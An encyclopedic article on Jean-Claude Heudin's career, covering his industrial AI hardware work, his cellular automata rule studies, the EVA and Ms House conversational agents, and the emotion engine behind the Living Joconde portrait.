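# Jean-Claude Heudin's career, research and writing on artificial life and AI

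## Who is Jean-Claude Heudin, and how did he come to lead a multimedia school?

Jean-Claude Heudin, born in 1957, is a French computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI), artificial life and the science of complex systems. He began in industry, working on hardware and software for running AI programs inside machines. He then moved to the Pôle Universitaire Léonard de Vinci, a higher-education campus at La Défense, the business district just west of Paris. He directed a research laboratory there and later headed the IIM, the multimedia school the laboratory belonged to.

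Researchers may know Heudin as editor of the proceedings of two Virtual Worlds conferences, held in Paris in 1998 and 2000. He also edited a 1999 book, *Virtual Worlds*, which aimed to make the production of such worlds "a legitimate field of scientific inquiry", according to a review by L. Douglas Kiel (2001). The wider public may know him through his French books on robots and artificial creatures, or through the Living Joconde of 2015, an animated Mona Lisa that reacts to the people in front of it. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 23 publications under *Jean-Claude Heudin* between 1985 and 2018: eighteen conference papers, three journal articles and the two volumes of proceedings.

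### Artificial life and the older AI

Artificial life is the study of man-made systems, mostly software, that behave like living things, for instance by growing, reproducing or evolving. Researchers usually work from the bottom up, programming many small parts, giving each a few rules for dealing with its neighbours, and observing what they do together. The standard example is a simulated flock of birds. Each bird keeps a minimum distance from its nearest neighbours, matches their speed and steers towards the middle of the group. The birds then move as a flock, and may split around an obstacle and rejoin behind it, although no line of the program describes a flock.

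Rule-based AI, the dominant commercial kind in the 1980s, took the opposite approach. An engineer questioned an expert and wrote down what the expert knew as if-then rules. A separate program, the inference engine, compared those rules with the facts in memory, applied one whose conditions held, added the conclusion to the facts and started again. The engineer could trace an answer back through the rules that produced it, but the system contained only what somebody had thought to write, so an unforeseen situation could leave it with no rule to apply.

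Artificial life often relies on a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects the better ones, and recombines and mutates them over many rounds. The user supplies a way of scoring candidates, and the algorithm searches for a good one. In one common version, a candidate's probability of becoming a parent is its score divided by the sum of all the scores in the population.

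Suppose, for example, that each candidate is a string of eight binary digits, scored by the number of ones it contains. If the scores in the population add up to 40, a string with five ones has a 5/40 chance, or 12.5%, of being selected at each draw. Suppose the draw picks 11110001 and 00101111, which both score 5. The algorithm cuts each string after the fourth digit and swaps the tails, which gives 11111111, with the maximum score of 8, and 00100001, with a score of 2. The next round of selection favours the higher-scoring string. Mutation occasionally flips a digit, which can restore a value that the whole population has lost. The search isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, but it can handle problems with too many possible answers to check one by one.

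Heudin tells the history of this change in *Les créatures artificielles*, which his publisher, Odile Jacob, presents in English as *Artificial Life* (2008). According to Odile Jacob, the first part runs from Palaeolithic paintings to the early 1980s and closes with "the decline of traditional artificial intelligence" and of the robots based on it. Heudin himself learned traditional AI well after that, as a working engineer. He was still publishing on rules and knowledge-based systems in 1985 and 1991, and companies kept investing in expert systems for much of the 1980s.

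### Ten years in industry

According to Odile Jacob's biographical note, Heudin worked in electronics and telecommunications for ten years before his academic post. The note doesn't mention an employer, dates or a degree. dblp lists no thesis, so neither source shows where he studied, whether he took a doctorate, or in what subject.

Judging by his publications, Heudin's decade in industry probably ran from about the mid-1980s to the mid-1990s. His first listed paper came out in 1985, when he was 27 or 28, and his last on industrial hardware in 1993. By 1996 he was writing in the journal *Complex Systems* about cellular automata, grids of cells that change state by a fixed local rule. The start date is less certain because the 1985 paper could also date from the end of his studies.

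Heudin wrote that paper, *Behavior Rule Systems for Distributed Process Control*, with B. Burg, Laurent Foulloy and Bertrand Zavidovique. Process control means keeping an industrial process, such as a furnace or a chemical reactor, in the state its operators want. A conventional controller measures the error, which is the gap between the desired value and the actual one, and computes a correction by a fixed formula. The usual formula adds terms for the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. This works well for one temperature or one flow, but it can't use what an experienced operator knows, for example that a sudden drop to zero on one gauge more likely means a dead sensor than a cold furnace. Rules can include such knowledge. In a distributed system, several controllers each manage one part of the plant and have to coordinate, so the rules must also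 cover what one controller does when another reports trouble.

Four years later, Heudin published *Toward embedded controllers for real-time applications of artificial intelligence* with Jean-Pierre Courrier and Christophe Metivier at a conference on industrial uses of AI. An embedded controller is a small computer built into the machine it controls, usually with little memory and power. A real-time system must produce the right answer before a deadline, so a braking command that arrives half a second late counts as an error.

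Rule-based programs are hard to use under such a constraint. If a rule has three conditions and the memory holds 100 facts, a naive inference engine may have to try 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, combinations to find out whether that one rule applies. With *n* facts and *k* conditions, the number is *n* to the power *k*. Better matching methods avoid most of this work in ordinary cases, but the worst case stays bad, and an engineer with a deadline has to plan for it. The engineer also can't easily tell in advance how many rounds of inference the program will need to reach a conclusion.

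By 1991 he had moved from applications to the operating system beneath them. *KOS: a knowledge-based operating system for real-time onboard applications of artificial intelligence* appeared under his name alone. An operating system divides a computer's processor, memory and devices among the programs that use them. A desktop system is designed to do this fairly and quickly on average. A real-time system gives each task a priority and lets urgent tasks interrupt the rest, so that it meets deadlines even when the machine is busy. "Onboard" suggests computers carried in a vehicle or craft, where no operator is present to restart a stalled program and the hardware is limited to what the craft can carry. A system like KOS was meant to run AI programs under those conditions, at a time when most AI software ran on laboratory workstations.

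The 1993 paper *A high performance RISC microprocessor*, written with F. Poirier, M. Belleville and C. Jaffard, is about the chip itself. RISC stands for "reduced instruction set computer". A program's running time is the number of instructions multiplied by the average number of clock cycles per instruction and the length of a cycle. Designers of older processors reduced the number of instructions by making them powerful and complicated, while RISC designers accept more instructions in order to reduce the cycles each one takes. If one chip needs a million instructions at four cycles each, it takes 4 million cycles, while a RISC chip that needs 1.3 million instructions at 1.2 cycles each takes 1.56 million. Simple instructions also tend to take the same time on every run, which helps when a program must finish by a deadline. The paper's title does not mention AI, so calling the chip an AI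 processor would be a guess.

In order, the four papers cover lower and lower layers of a computer, from the rules to the controller that runs them, then the operating system and the processor. Heudin still drew on this background after his subject changed. In 1998 he and Philippe Millet used a genetic algorithm in a paper on the fault tolerance of a large parallel computer, one with many processors each running its own program.

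### The Pôle Léonard de Vinci and the IIM

The IIM, one of the schools of the Pôle Léonard de Vinci, has changed its name but kept its initials. It appears as the Institut international du multimédia in a French defence ministry library record for Heudin's *Les créatures artificielles* (2007), and Odile Jacob still used an English version of that name in its note to his *Robots and Avatars* (2009). Later sources have "Internet" in place of "international", as in the present name, Institut de l'Internet et du Multimédia. Both names suggest a focus on digital media, but neither the library record nor Odile Jacob's note describes the school's courses.

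Heudin held two posts at the IIM with easily confused titles. In 2007, 2008 and 2009 he was director of its research laboratory, and Odile Jacob also calls him a professor. Someone else probably headed the school then, since no biography from those years lists him as its head. None includes a starting date for the laboratory post.

Heudin's move from engineering onboard computers to leading a multimedia school is partly explained by where he thought artificial life had gone. In Odile Jacob's outline of *Artificial Life*, the field now belongs primarily to cyberspace, virtual reality, video games and other entertainment products, which is close to what a multimedia school is for. His papers had been moving the same way for a decade. In 1997 he and Cristina Cuenca wrote about software agents that learn users' profiles for broadcasting on the Internet. In 2000 he and Axel Buendia wrote about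 digital creatures in real-time 3D games, where the program, like one in an onboard computer, must produce its answer before a deadline, here the next frame on the screen. In 2007 he and Millet published on extracting information from the web for a conversational agent, a program that holds a dialogue in ordinary language.

In a report on the Living Joconde, an animated portrait, the Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal called Heudin "the head of the Paris Internet and Multimedia Institute" and credited the institute with the portrait's AI system. The report is undated, but *Art at Laval Virtual*, an article in the digital art directory Diccan, described the work as still in progress in the spring of 2015 and announced its first showing for that June. Heudin was therefore head of the school in about 2015. He had taken over sometime after November 2009, when Odile Jacob still introduced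 him as director of the laboratory. How he was appointed is not recorded in these accounts, but he was most likely promoted from within, since he had already run the school's research for years.

There is little record of Heudin's teaching beyond his title of professor. The clearest evidence is in the same article, where Diccan lists "several students" in the team that built the Living Joconde under Heudin and Florent Aziosmanoff, so students at the school worked on one of its director's research projects. Diccan's directory entry for the IIM names only one work, Heudin's 2015 paper on the portrait's emotion engine, the part of the program that computes a simulated emotional state and uses it to influence what the portrait shows.

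### Later work

It is hard to establish when Heudin became head of the school or when he gave up the post. He continued to publish on emotion in conversational agents until 2018. In April 2019 he spoke at an event held by the French bank Societe Generale. The bank's article about the talk, *In search of Proustian AI*, introduced him as a professor and researcher and mentioned no school. He may have left the IIM by then, though the bank could easily have omitted his affiliation.

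Heudin has spent part of his time on music since 2017, when he started Angelia, an artistic and research project whose name combines "angel" and IA, the French abbreviation for AI. Angelia is described on the forum of IRCAM, the Paris institute for research in acoustics and music, as a hybrid generative AI intended to enhance the artist's creativity in composing and extend what the artist can do in performance.

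Heudin also uses Angelia to experiment with what he calls quantum notes, or "qunotes". A written note has one pitch, but a qunote can hold several at once in what physicists call a superposition, like a qubit, the unit of information in a quantum computer. Each pitch has a number called its amplitude, and the square of the amplitude's size is the probability of hearing that pitch when the note sounds. With amplitudes of 0.8 for C and 0.6 for E, the listener would hear C in 64% of performances and E in 36%. Two qunotes can also be entangled, so that their outcomes are linked.

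Quantum computers with several qubits are hard for the public to access, so Angelia simulates most of the quantum effects on an ordinary computer. Heudin's project has also developed an optical device with one real qubit. That is enough to try out superposition, but entangling two notes takes at least two qubits, so the music still relies on simulation for entanglement. Heudin presented the work at the IRCAM Forum Workshops in March 2026, at the age of 68 or 69, in *Generative Music from the Quantum World*.

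## What did he contribute to artificial life?

Heudin's best-documented work in artificial life concerns cellular automata, grids of cells that follow a fixed local rule. He published two journal articles on them, in 1996 and 1997, soon after he moved from industry to the Pôle Léonard de Vinci. Both start from the Game of Life, which the British mathematician John Conway introduced in 1970.

### Conway's Game of Life

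The game has no players and runs on a square grid. Each cell is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, including diagonal ones, and all cells update at the same time. Under the rules in LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life*, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

The short name for this rule is B3/S23, with B for birth and S for survival. Other rules of the same type have different digits. Eppstein (2009) explains in *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* that each digit from 0 to 8 can be present or absent after each letter. This gives 2^9 = 512 possibilities for B and 512 for S, or 512 × 512 = 2^18 = 262,144 rules in total.

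In a row of three live cells, each end cell has one live neighbour, so it dies. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells directly above and below it each touch all three live cells, so they come to life. The row is now vertical, and the same rules turn it back in the second step.

```
Start     Step 1    Step 2
. . .     . # .     . . .
# # #     . # .     # # #
. . .     . # .     . . .
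```

Other patterns travel, such as the glider, which cycles through a few shapes and returns to its first shape a little further along. A stream of gliders can carry data, with a glider for each 1 and a gap for each 0, and collisions between streams can act as logic gates. *Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Conway's Game of Life in the Entropy–Complexity Plane* (2026) notes that Life is Turing complete, which means that with the right starting pattern and enough room, it can carry out any computation that a computer can.

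### A second game of Life

In the mid-1990s, several authors thought that Life was an exception among two-dimensional rules. In *A New Candidate Rule for the Game of Two-dimensional Life*, Heudin (1996) proposed a second rule "worthy of the name". He took the phrase and its two-part test from Carter Bays, who had been looking for three-dimensional versions of the game. A random blob of live cells must eventually stop growing, and a glider must appear by itself from random starting patterns. In *A Note About the Discovery of Many New Rules for the Game*, Bays also requires a rule to treat all touching neighbours alike, which every B/S rule does.

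Heudin's rule is B3/S13. Birth works as in Conway's game, but a live cell survives with one or three live neighbours instead of two or three. In the same row of three, the end cells survive, the middle one dies, and one cell comes to life above it and another below. Each of the four live cells then has two live neighbours, so they all die.

```
Start     Step 1    Step 2
. . .     . # .     . . .
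# # #     # . #     . . .
. . .     . # .     . . .
```

Heudin's name for the rule, "Life 1133", can mislead. It uses the notation of Bays (1987), in which four digits give the lowest and highest neighbour counts for survival, then the lowest and highest for birth. In Bays's notation, 1133 would be B3/S1. But Heudin applies the birth condition first, to both live and dead cells, so a live cell with three neighbours also survives. Conway's rule, 2333, is the same on either reading because its survival range already includes three.

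His figures confirm this. A cell and its eight neighbours can be in 2^9 = 512 configurations. Of the possible arrangements of the neighbours, 56 have exactly three alive and 8 have exactly one alive. B3/S13 therefore produces a live cell in 56 births and 56 + 8 survivals, or 120 configurations, and 120/512 is 0.234375, the value Heudin prints. B3/S1 would give 0.125, and Conway's rule gives 140/512, or about 0.273.

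Heudin also estimated how the density of live cells changes. If a fraction *x* of the cells is alive, and cells are independent of one another, the expected fraction in the next step is

56x³(1 − x)⁶ + 56x⁴(1 − x)⁵ + 8x²(1 − x)⁷.

The first term counts births, the second counts survivals with three neighbours, and the third counts survivals with one. Applying the formula repeatedly from a half-full grid gives a steady density of about 32%, but Heudin's runs thinned out to small, scattered patterns. The estimate fails because neighbouring cells are no longer independent after the first step.

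Heudin ran the rule on a 64 × 64 grid whose opposite edges join, starting with half the cells alive at random. Most runs settled before generation 50, while Conway's Life generally took more than 1,000 generations under the same conditions. The most common survivor was a pair of adjacent live cells, the "small block". He also found many oscillators, most of them with a period of two. The "barber pole" oscillator can be any length, and the "alien clock" repeats every ten generations.

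The glider appeared after only ten random starts. It moves one cell every four generations, as fast as Conway's glider, but horizontally or vertically instead of diagonally. When it hits a small block, the two combine into what Heudin called a "fighter". The fighter can send a pulse along a line of small blocks to destroy an object at the far end. The pulse travels one cell per generation, the highest speed possible when cells affect only their immediate neighbours.

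Heudin hoped to show that his rule, like Conway's, could support any computation. He had some of the parts. Two gliders that meet head-on can annihilate each other, and a pair of oscillators he called the "star gate" destroys any glider that enters the gap between them. But he hadn't found a glider gun, a pattern that keeps emitting gliders, so he had no data stream to compute with.

The rule may also be less lifelike than he thought. He put it in Class IV of the physicist Stephen Wolfram's scheme, which is for complex behaviour, with moving patterns and a long wait before things settle. Heudin's rule has the moving patterns but doesn't take long to settle, which surprised him. Eppstein points out that even Conway's Life is hard to place, since nobody has ruled out that all its random starts end as in Class II, with only stable or oscillating patterns left.

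Enthusiasts now call B3/S13 "LowLife" and still work on it. In 2026 *LowLife zone*, TheWayOfTheCon's user page on LifeWiki, reported that random starts usually settle in about 30 generations, much as Heudin had found. Heudin did not report what the page lists as the most common moving pattern, the "sidewinder", which travels diagonally. His glider matches the second most common, the "creeper". Enthusiasts have since built patterns that grow forever, but the page still lists a gun as the biggest goal, thirty years after Heudin began looking for one. One obstacle is that most stable patterns break when anything hits them.

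Heudin was right that Life is not unique, though he wasn't the first to notice. David Bell had described HighLife, or B36/S23, in an unpublished 1994 article. Eppstein says it has many of the same patterns as Life and also seems to settle down from random starts. Moving patterns also turned out to be common. Eppstein found them in 10,736 of the 16,384 rules that have birth on three neighbours but not on zero, one or two. He suggests looking instead for rules in which some patterns escape any box drawn around them and others die out. LowLife meets both conditions, since its glider escapes and the row of three cells dies out, but many other rules do too.

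### Sorting 1,296 rules

LowLife had turned up during a wider survey of Life-like rules. *Complexity Classes in the Two-dimensional Life Cellular Automata Subspace* (Magnier, Lattaud and Heudin, 1997) covered every rule in which the neighbour counts for birth and for survival each form an unbroken range between 1 and 8. There are 36 possible ranges for each, giving 1,296 rules. LowLife isn't among them, because its survival counts, 1 and 3, skip 2.

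The three researchers ran each rule several times, with 10%, 20%, 50% and 80% of the cells alive at the start, and judged the results by eye. They defined ten classes by whether the live area died away, reached a limit or grew without end, and whether most cells then became stable, repeated a short cycle or behaved chaotically.

| Class | Growth | Behaviour of most cells | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
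| 1 | Dies away | Dead, with a few small patterns left | B3/S23 (Conway's Life) |
| 2 | Bounded | Stable | B4567/S2345678 |
| 3 | Bounded | Short cycle | B678/S3456 |
| 4 | Bounded | Chaotic | B345678/S456 |
| 5 | Unlimited | Stable | B2345/S234567 |
| 6 | Unlimited | Short cycle | B12345678/S3 |
| 7 | Unlimited | Chaotic, with brief stable patches | B1/S4567 |
| 8 | Unlimited | Cycle of two, with chaotic moving areas | B123456/S123456 |
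| 9 | Unlimited | Chaotic, with shrinking spots | B23456/S345 |
| 10 | Unlimited | Fully chaotic | B1/S1 |

Conway's Life shares Class 1 with rules whose patterns die out, so the classes don't identify the interesting rules. Magnier and colleagues found those separately by searching for gliders. They also gave Life's typical settling time as 500 generations, half the figure in Heudin's paper from the year before.

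They mainly wanted to test the "edge of chaos" hypothesis of Christopher Langton, one of the founders of artificial life. Langton proposed that complex behaviour occurs near a boundary between ordered and chaotic rules. He used a number, lambda, to locate this boundary. For two-state automata, lambda is the share of configurations that produce a live cell (120/512 for LowLife). As lambda rises from 0 to 0.5, rules should pass from order through complexity to chaos.

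Lambda was generally a poor guide to how a rule would behave. Heudin had already found dull rules with values close to Life's. One of them, B5/S25 in his way of applying the rules, has exactly the same value as Life, 140/512, because there are as many ways to choose five neighbours out of eight as three, but nearly all its cells end up in the same state. The survey of 1,296 rules found no concentration of chaotic rules near 0.5. Lambda was a better guide to growth, since rules with high values tended to grow without limit.

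Magnier and colleagues found more support for the idea of a boundary. They arranged the rules on a four-dimensional map, with one dimension for each end of the two ranges, and found that rules with similar behaviour formed blocks with clear edges. For each rule, they then ran every pattern that fits in a 4 × 5 rectangle, about a million (2^20) in all, for ten generations. They found 18 gliders, including all those they had found from random starts. The gliders occurred only in rules whose lowest birth count was two or three. The team ruled out those with a lowest count of two as candidates for computation, because they all grow without limit and rarely leave stable patterns. The remaining glider rules lay near the boundary between order and chaos.

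Magnier and colleagues called this partial confirmation, which seems fair. They judged nearness by looking at maps, and they did not count the rules without gliders that lay equally near the boundary. On a map with many boundaries, that number could be large. They acknowledged that some rules were hard to classify by eye and that a search limited to small patterns could miss gliders.

Later researchers found more in the discarded rules than the 1997 paper predicted, and their work suggests that unlimited growth doesn't rule out useful computation. Eppstein describes work by Genaro Martínez and others on one of those rules, B2/S7, in which collisions between moving patterns simulate logic circuits and oscillators serve as memory. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) lists in its references both the 1997 survey and a study of computation in another discarded rule,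 B2/S2345678.

The survey also described Conway's Life as the only cellular automaton its authors knew to have been proved universal. Sapin, Bailleux and colleagues (2004), in *A New Universal Cellular Automaton Discovered by Evolutionary Algorithms*, added another with two states and eight neighbours. Its rule depends on the arrangement of live neighbours as well as their number, so there were 2^102 rules to choose from. They used one evolutionary search to find rules with gliders, picked one that also had a gun, and used a second search to find an "eater" that absorbs gliders. They then built logic gates from these parts and simulated Life.

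In *Phenomenology of reaction-diffusion binary-state cellular automata* (2005), Adamatzky, Juárez Martínez and Seck Tuoh Mora returned to a set of 1,296 rules built from ranges. They treated the rules as simple models of chemical reactions and classified them by the shapes they produce. The online *Complex Cellular Automata Repository* cites the 1997 survey as an earlier study of this family of rules.

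### Repairing a parallel computer

With Philippe Millet, Heudin applied a genetic algorithm to the problem of keeping a large parallel computer running when some of its processors fail. dblp lists two papers on this, both at a conference on evolvable systems. The 1998 paper concerns the genetic algorithm, and the 2000 paper compares three heuristics, which are methods for finding a good answer that isn't guaranteed to be the best one.

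A small example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose five processors stand in a row, with the first four running tasks A, B, C and D and the fifth as a spare. Each task passes data to the next. If processor 2 fails, the simplest repair is to move B to processor 5, but the data then travels 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 places. Moving B, C and D one place along reduces the distance to 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, but requires moving three tasks instead of one. With 64 tasks and 64 working processors, there are about 10^89 possible assignments, far too many to check.

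A genetic algorithm was probably one of the three heuristics, given Millet and Heudin's earlier paper. It could represent each repair as a list of processors, one for each task, and score it by the distance the data travels and the number of tasks that move. Swapping parts of two lists can assign two tasks to the same processor, so recombination needs some care. This is one natural design, but the bibliography does not record how Millet and Heudin encoded or scored a repair, or which heuristic did best.

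### The Virtual Worlds conferences

Heudin also tried to build a research community around artificial life. The two Virtual Worlds conferences took place on 1–3 July 1998 and 5–7 July 2000. Virtual reality researchers had mostly been designing three-dimensional spaces for people to enter, while artificial life researchers simulated organisms. The conferences were meant to combine the two fields, so that a virtual world could have inhabitants that grow, behave and evolve by themselves.

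The artist Joseph Nechvatal wrote an enthusiastic account of the second meeting, *On The Virtual Worlds 2000 Conference*. Heudin, who was already director of the institute's laboratory, chaired the meeting. He opened with a short talk on its goals and presented the combined field as a new medium for science, technology and art. The keynote speakers were Bruce Damer, Ken Perlin and Claude Lattaud, Heudin's co-author from 1997. The topics included computer graphics, simulated ecosystems, online communities and evolutionary art.

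Nechvatal thought the 2000 meeting was better organised than the first, with a single thread and keynote speakers who did not dominate the discussion. But he called the practical applications, such as game characters and online education, "rather banal", and admitted that most people had no special interest in either field. He was a participant whose own art dealt with these themes, so his account is a better guide to the mood of the meeting than to its scientific results.

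Heudin's edited book *Virtual Worlds: Synthetic Universes, Digital Life, and Complexity* covers similar ground. It came out in 1999 and Kiel reviewed it in 2001, so the 2004 date given by a book-review site at the University of York must refer to a later printing. Heudin wrote the opening chapter, and the biologist Thomas Ray wrote one on an evolutionary approach to synthetic biology. Other chapters cover virtual humans, a virtual Great Barrier Reef, simulated soccer and art. On his website, Jeffrey Ventrella, who wrote the chapter on animated artificial life, recommends Heudin's overview of cellular automata in the book.

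### Evolution in physical systems

After the conferences, Heudin moved further from grid-based models. The York site lists two of his papers in the proceedings of Artificial Life VIII. One is about LifeDrop and a model of speciation, the splitting of one species into two, in which stress plays a part. In the other, he looks for complexity classes among "three-dimensional gravitational agents", which extends the question of the 1997 survey to objects moving in space.

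He returned to physics in 2009, when he wrote a paper with Jean-Claude Torrel and Lattaud that treats the Antennae, a pair of colliding galaxies, as a complex system. That year he also published *The Origin of Evolution in Physical Systems* as sole author. The title suggests that evolution began in physical matter before there was life, but dblp doesn't include the paper's argument or model.

Such a thesis would have trouble accounting for inheritance, a difficulty that biology doesn't have. Evolution by natural selection needs inheritance, variation, and differences in survival or reproduction. Physical systems easily supply the last two, since stars and crystals vary and some last longer than others. But a star that lasts does not usually produce copies of itself. A convincing model would have to show how something like inheritance can arise from physical laws alone, without the programmer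 building it in.

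## How did he try to give conversational programs personality and emotion?

From 2004 to 2018, Heudin applied ideas from artificial life to conversation by building a series of agents out of small interacting parts. He wanted each agent to come across as a character with a history, moods and a way of talking. He thought most existing programs had too simple a personality. The best-known was still Eliza, which Joseph Weizenbaum had written at MIT in the 1960s. It imitates a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentence into a question. In *A Schizophrenic Approach for Intelligent Conversational Agents* (2011), Heudin wrote that nobody had made a real breakthrough since Eliza.

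### The Evolutionary Virtual Agent

Heudin introduced the Evolutionary Virtual Agent (EVA) in *Evolutionary virtual agent* (2004). EVA was a talking character for mobile devices, with an animated 3D face and access to the web. The early versions drew the face from about 100 to 500 polygons, the flat pieces that make up a 3D model. Heudin (2005) explained in *EVA version 3 work in progress* that he switched to images computed in advance for the next version, so that a more realistic face could run on the web without a powerful graphics engine.

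*Evolutionary Virtual Agent at an Exhibition* (2008), his fullest account of the program, describes a version he showed to the public in March 2007. A "behavioral engine" produces the replies, and a network server connects it to the chat window, the speech software and the animated face. The engine has ten layers of rules. The lowest deal with tricks, bad language and emotional reactions. Above them come small talk, the character's identity, its backstory and its job. Three more layers are for learning about users, remembering information and searching the web, and the top layer supplies an evasive answer when no other layer has a suitable one. Heudin adapted this layered design from the roboticist Rodney Brooks's "subsumption" architecture. Each layer can use only the ones below it.

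When a visitor types "see you", the engine first applies rewriting rules, which expand "you're" to "you are", for example. It then looks for keywords and groups them into categories, so that "hello" and "hi" both count as greetings. Next it checks the conditions of its behaviour rules. The farewell rule applies if the sentence contains a goodbye word or the phrase "see you". It gives the face a happy expression and picks a goodbye at random from a list. These if-then rules resemble those from Heudin's industrial years, and he cites his 1985 paper on process control when he describes them.

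The "evolutionary" part was supposed to come from genetic programming, a kind of genetic algorithm in which the candidates are programs. EVA's scripting language, Scheme, suits this because its programs are nested lists, and swapping pieces between two lists often produces a program that still runs. If one rule answers a goodbye with a happy face and another answers an insult with a surprised face, a swap could produce a rule that answers an insult with a happy face. Rules would then survive based on some score, such as how long users keep talking.

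None of this happened at the exhibition, because Heudin had switched off the three layers meant for learning, memory and web search and had left the evolution of new rules to a future study. He was still proposing it in 2011. The exhibition version relied on 80 rules, so "evolutionary" mostly described what he planned for the program.

### What visitors did with it

The exhibition presented EVA as an oracle from a cyberpunk world. The team projected EVA's face onto a life-sized sculpture of a head and upper body, and visitors stood in front of it and typed. Hundreds of people talked to EVA over two weeks, and Heudin recorded all the conversations.

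Many visitors had no questions for the oracle and tried to trick it with nonsense, repeated sentences, insults and sexual remarks. In the conversation Heudin prints, a visitor typed random letters, and EVA replied that its program might be corrupted. Heudin thought people did this to reassure themselves that they were superior to the machine. He called this a "limited Turing test", after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. If EVA passed, visitors went on to a more useful exchange, which he called "coupling".

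Heudin concluded that an agent should never seem more intelligent than the user and should answer insults with humour. He also found that open-ended replies worked better than precise ones, because users supplied much of the meaning themselves. This helps explain how a program with 80 rules could entertain a crowd, but it also makes the crowd's enthusiasm poor evidence that the program was intelligent. Heudin reported that most visitors were very enthusiastic, but he cited no count or questionnaire.

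In *The Media Equation and Artificial Creatures* (2011), Heudin endorsed Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's view that people automatically treat media as social partners, being polite to them and assigning them a personality. His own work led him to think this was also true of artificial creatures.

EVA's first online application, Alicia, was more practical. It answered questions in French about starting a company, on behalf of the Hauts-de-Seine authorities near Paris. It had nearly 500 rules and a conventional single personality. When Heudin (2009) announced Alicia on his blog page *Robots & Avatars*, he reassured readers that it did not use the "schizophrenic" design he was developing at the same time.

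### Several personalities in one program

In that design, several personalities each propose a reply and a selection step picks one. Heudin used the word "schizophrenic" as a metaphor and noted that the medical term for multiple personalities is dissociative identity disorder. He borrowed the idea of a many-sided character from novelists and screenwriters.

His test case was Ms House, a virtual psychoanalyst who offers to measure the user's IQ. He modelled the character on the sarcastic doctor in the television series *House* and on Minna Bernays, Sigmund Freud's sister-in-law. Ms House consisted of twelve "nano-agents", small programs that exchange messages. One contained the character's life story, another used lines adapted from the series, and a third was a version of Eliza. Others gave neutral replies, answered questions about intelligence, ran the IQ test or reacted when the user stayed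 silent. Of the two that did not speak, one logged the conversation and the other selected the replies.

Heudin wrote the nano-agents in nanoScheme, a cut-down version of Scheme inspired by RISC processors. He also added commands inspired by Thomas Ray's simulated organisms, including one that lets a nano-agent create another.

Here is how Ms House handles the question "What is your problem?":

1. The program sends the question to all the nano-agents.
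2. Each one applies its own rules and may send back a "thought", which is a possible reply with a numerical weight. The House nano-agent offers "Sorry, it's not nice to laugh at mad people", and in Heudin's example of a message this has a weight of 100.5.
3. The selector makes a random draw, using the weights as a genetic algorithm uses scores to pick parents. If Eliza and Neutral had also replied, with weights of 60 and 40, House would have a chance of 100.5/200.5, or about 50%.
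4. The winning thought appears on the screen. In Heudin's sample conversation, House won.

Evolution of the rules remained a plan, but this "roulette wheel" draw went into the agents that Heudin actually tested.

Heudin compared Ms House with Eliza and with Alice, a popular chatbot by Richard Wallace, using the same scripted conversation. Of Ms House's 13 replies, five came from House, two each from Minna and Neutral, and one each from four others. He thought the replies balanced cynicism with the character's other traits. But he judged his own program on a single conversation, with no outside raters, and admitted that Ms House was sometimes incoherent.

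He blamed the fixed weights, which make House as strong a candidate after an apology as after an insult. He proposed weights that would change with the character's emotional state and the recent conversation.

Heudin kept adding personalities. By April 2011 he had nearly 30 and wanted more than 100. He expected a coherent identity to emerge from their interactions "at the edge of order and chaos", an idea his 1997 survey of cellular automata had only partly supported. In a conversation, too much order means fixed or repeated replies, and too much chaos means replies unrelated to what the user said. Adding personalities increases variety but doesn't by itself make the replies coherent. A random draw from 100 thoughts of similar weight has about a 1% chance of picking the best one.

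### Lövheim's cube and the emotion engine

EVA had used a standard psychological model that describes an emotional state by its levels of pleasure, arousal and dominance. In *A Connexionist Model for Emotions in Digital Agents* (2016), Heudin replaced it with a cube that Hugo Lövheim had proposed in 2012. Its three axes are the levels of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Each corner is a different combination of high or low levels and stands for a basic emotion.

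| Emotion | Serotonin | Dopamine | Noradrenaline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | Low | Low | Low |
| Distress | Low | Low | High |
| Fear | Low | High | Low |
| Anger | Low | High | High |
| Disgust | High | Low | Low |
| Surprise | High | Low | High |
| Enjoyment | High | High | Low |
| Interest | High | High | High |

Lövheim published the cube as a hypothesis about the brain. Heudin's engine doesn't depend on that hypothesis being true, because it handles three numbers between 0 and 1 and would work the same way if the numbers had other names.

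The engine has three layers. Emotions are brief reactions to events, moods last longer, and personality stays fixed. Heudin describes personality with the "Big Five" traits of psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Together, these traits determine the character's resting point in the cube. An event suddenly raises one or more chemical levels, which moves the character away from that point, and the levels then drift back.

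At each tick of an internal clock, the engine updates the levels and measures the distance from the current state to every corner. For a corner at (*Sₑ*, *Dₑ*, *Nₑ*), the distance is

d = √((S − Sₑ)² + (D − Dₑ)² + (N − Nₑ)²).

Suppose serotonin is at 0.6, dopamine at 0.7 and noradrenaline at 0.3. The engine selects enjoyment, at (1, 1, 0), because it is the nearest corner, 0.58 away. The next nearest is fear, at (0, 1, 0), which is 0.73 away. If serotonin falls below 0.5 and the other levels stay the same, fear becomes the nearest corner. A small change near the middle of the cube can therefore switch the character to a very different emotion.

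Heudin built the engine as a set of seven small neural networks. Only the network that turns incoming signals into chemical changes uses learned weights. In the other six, Heudin programmed what each neuron computes, including the distance formula.

### The Living Joconde

Heudin first used the engine in the Living Joconde, or Living Mona Lisa, an animated portrait that doesn't speak. He developed the portrait with the artist Florent Aziosmanoff, who promotes what he calls "living art", works that perceive spectators and respond to them to convey the artist's message. About 40 technicians and artists worked on it for nearly a year, according to The Free Press Journal. The Paris region partly funded the project, and the Louvre supplied a high-definition image of the painting.

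A Kinect 2, a motion sensor made for video games, tracks up to six people and their facial expressions. It sends 13 variables to the emotion engine, which updates the portrait's emotional state every 20 milliseconds. Heudin gave Mona Lisa high scores for openness (0.7) and conscientiousness (0.8) and a very low score for neuroticism (0.1). The emotional state returns to its resting point at a rate of 0.01 per update. If that means 1% of the remaining distance, half the effect of an event disappears in about 1.4 seconds.

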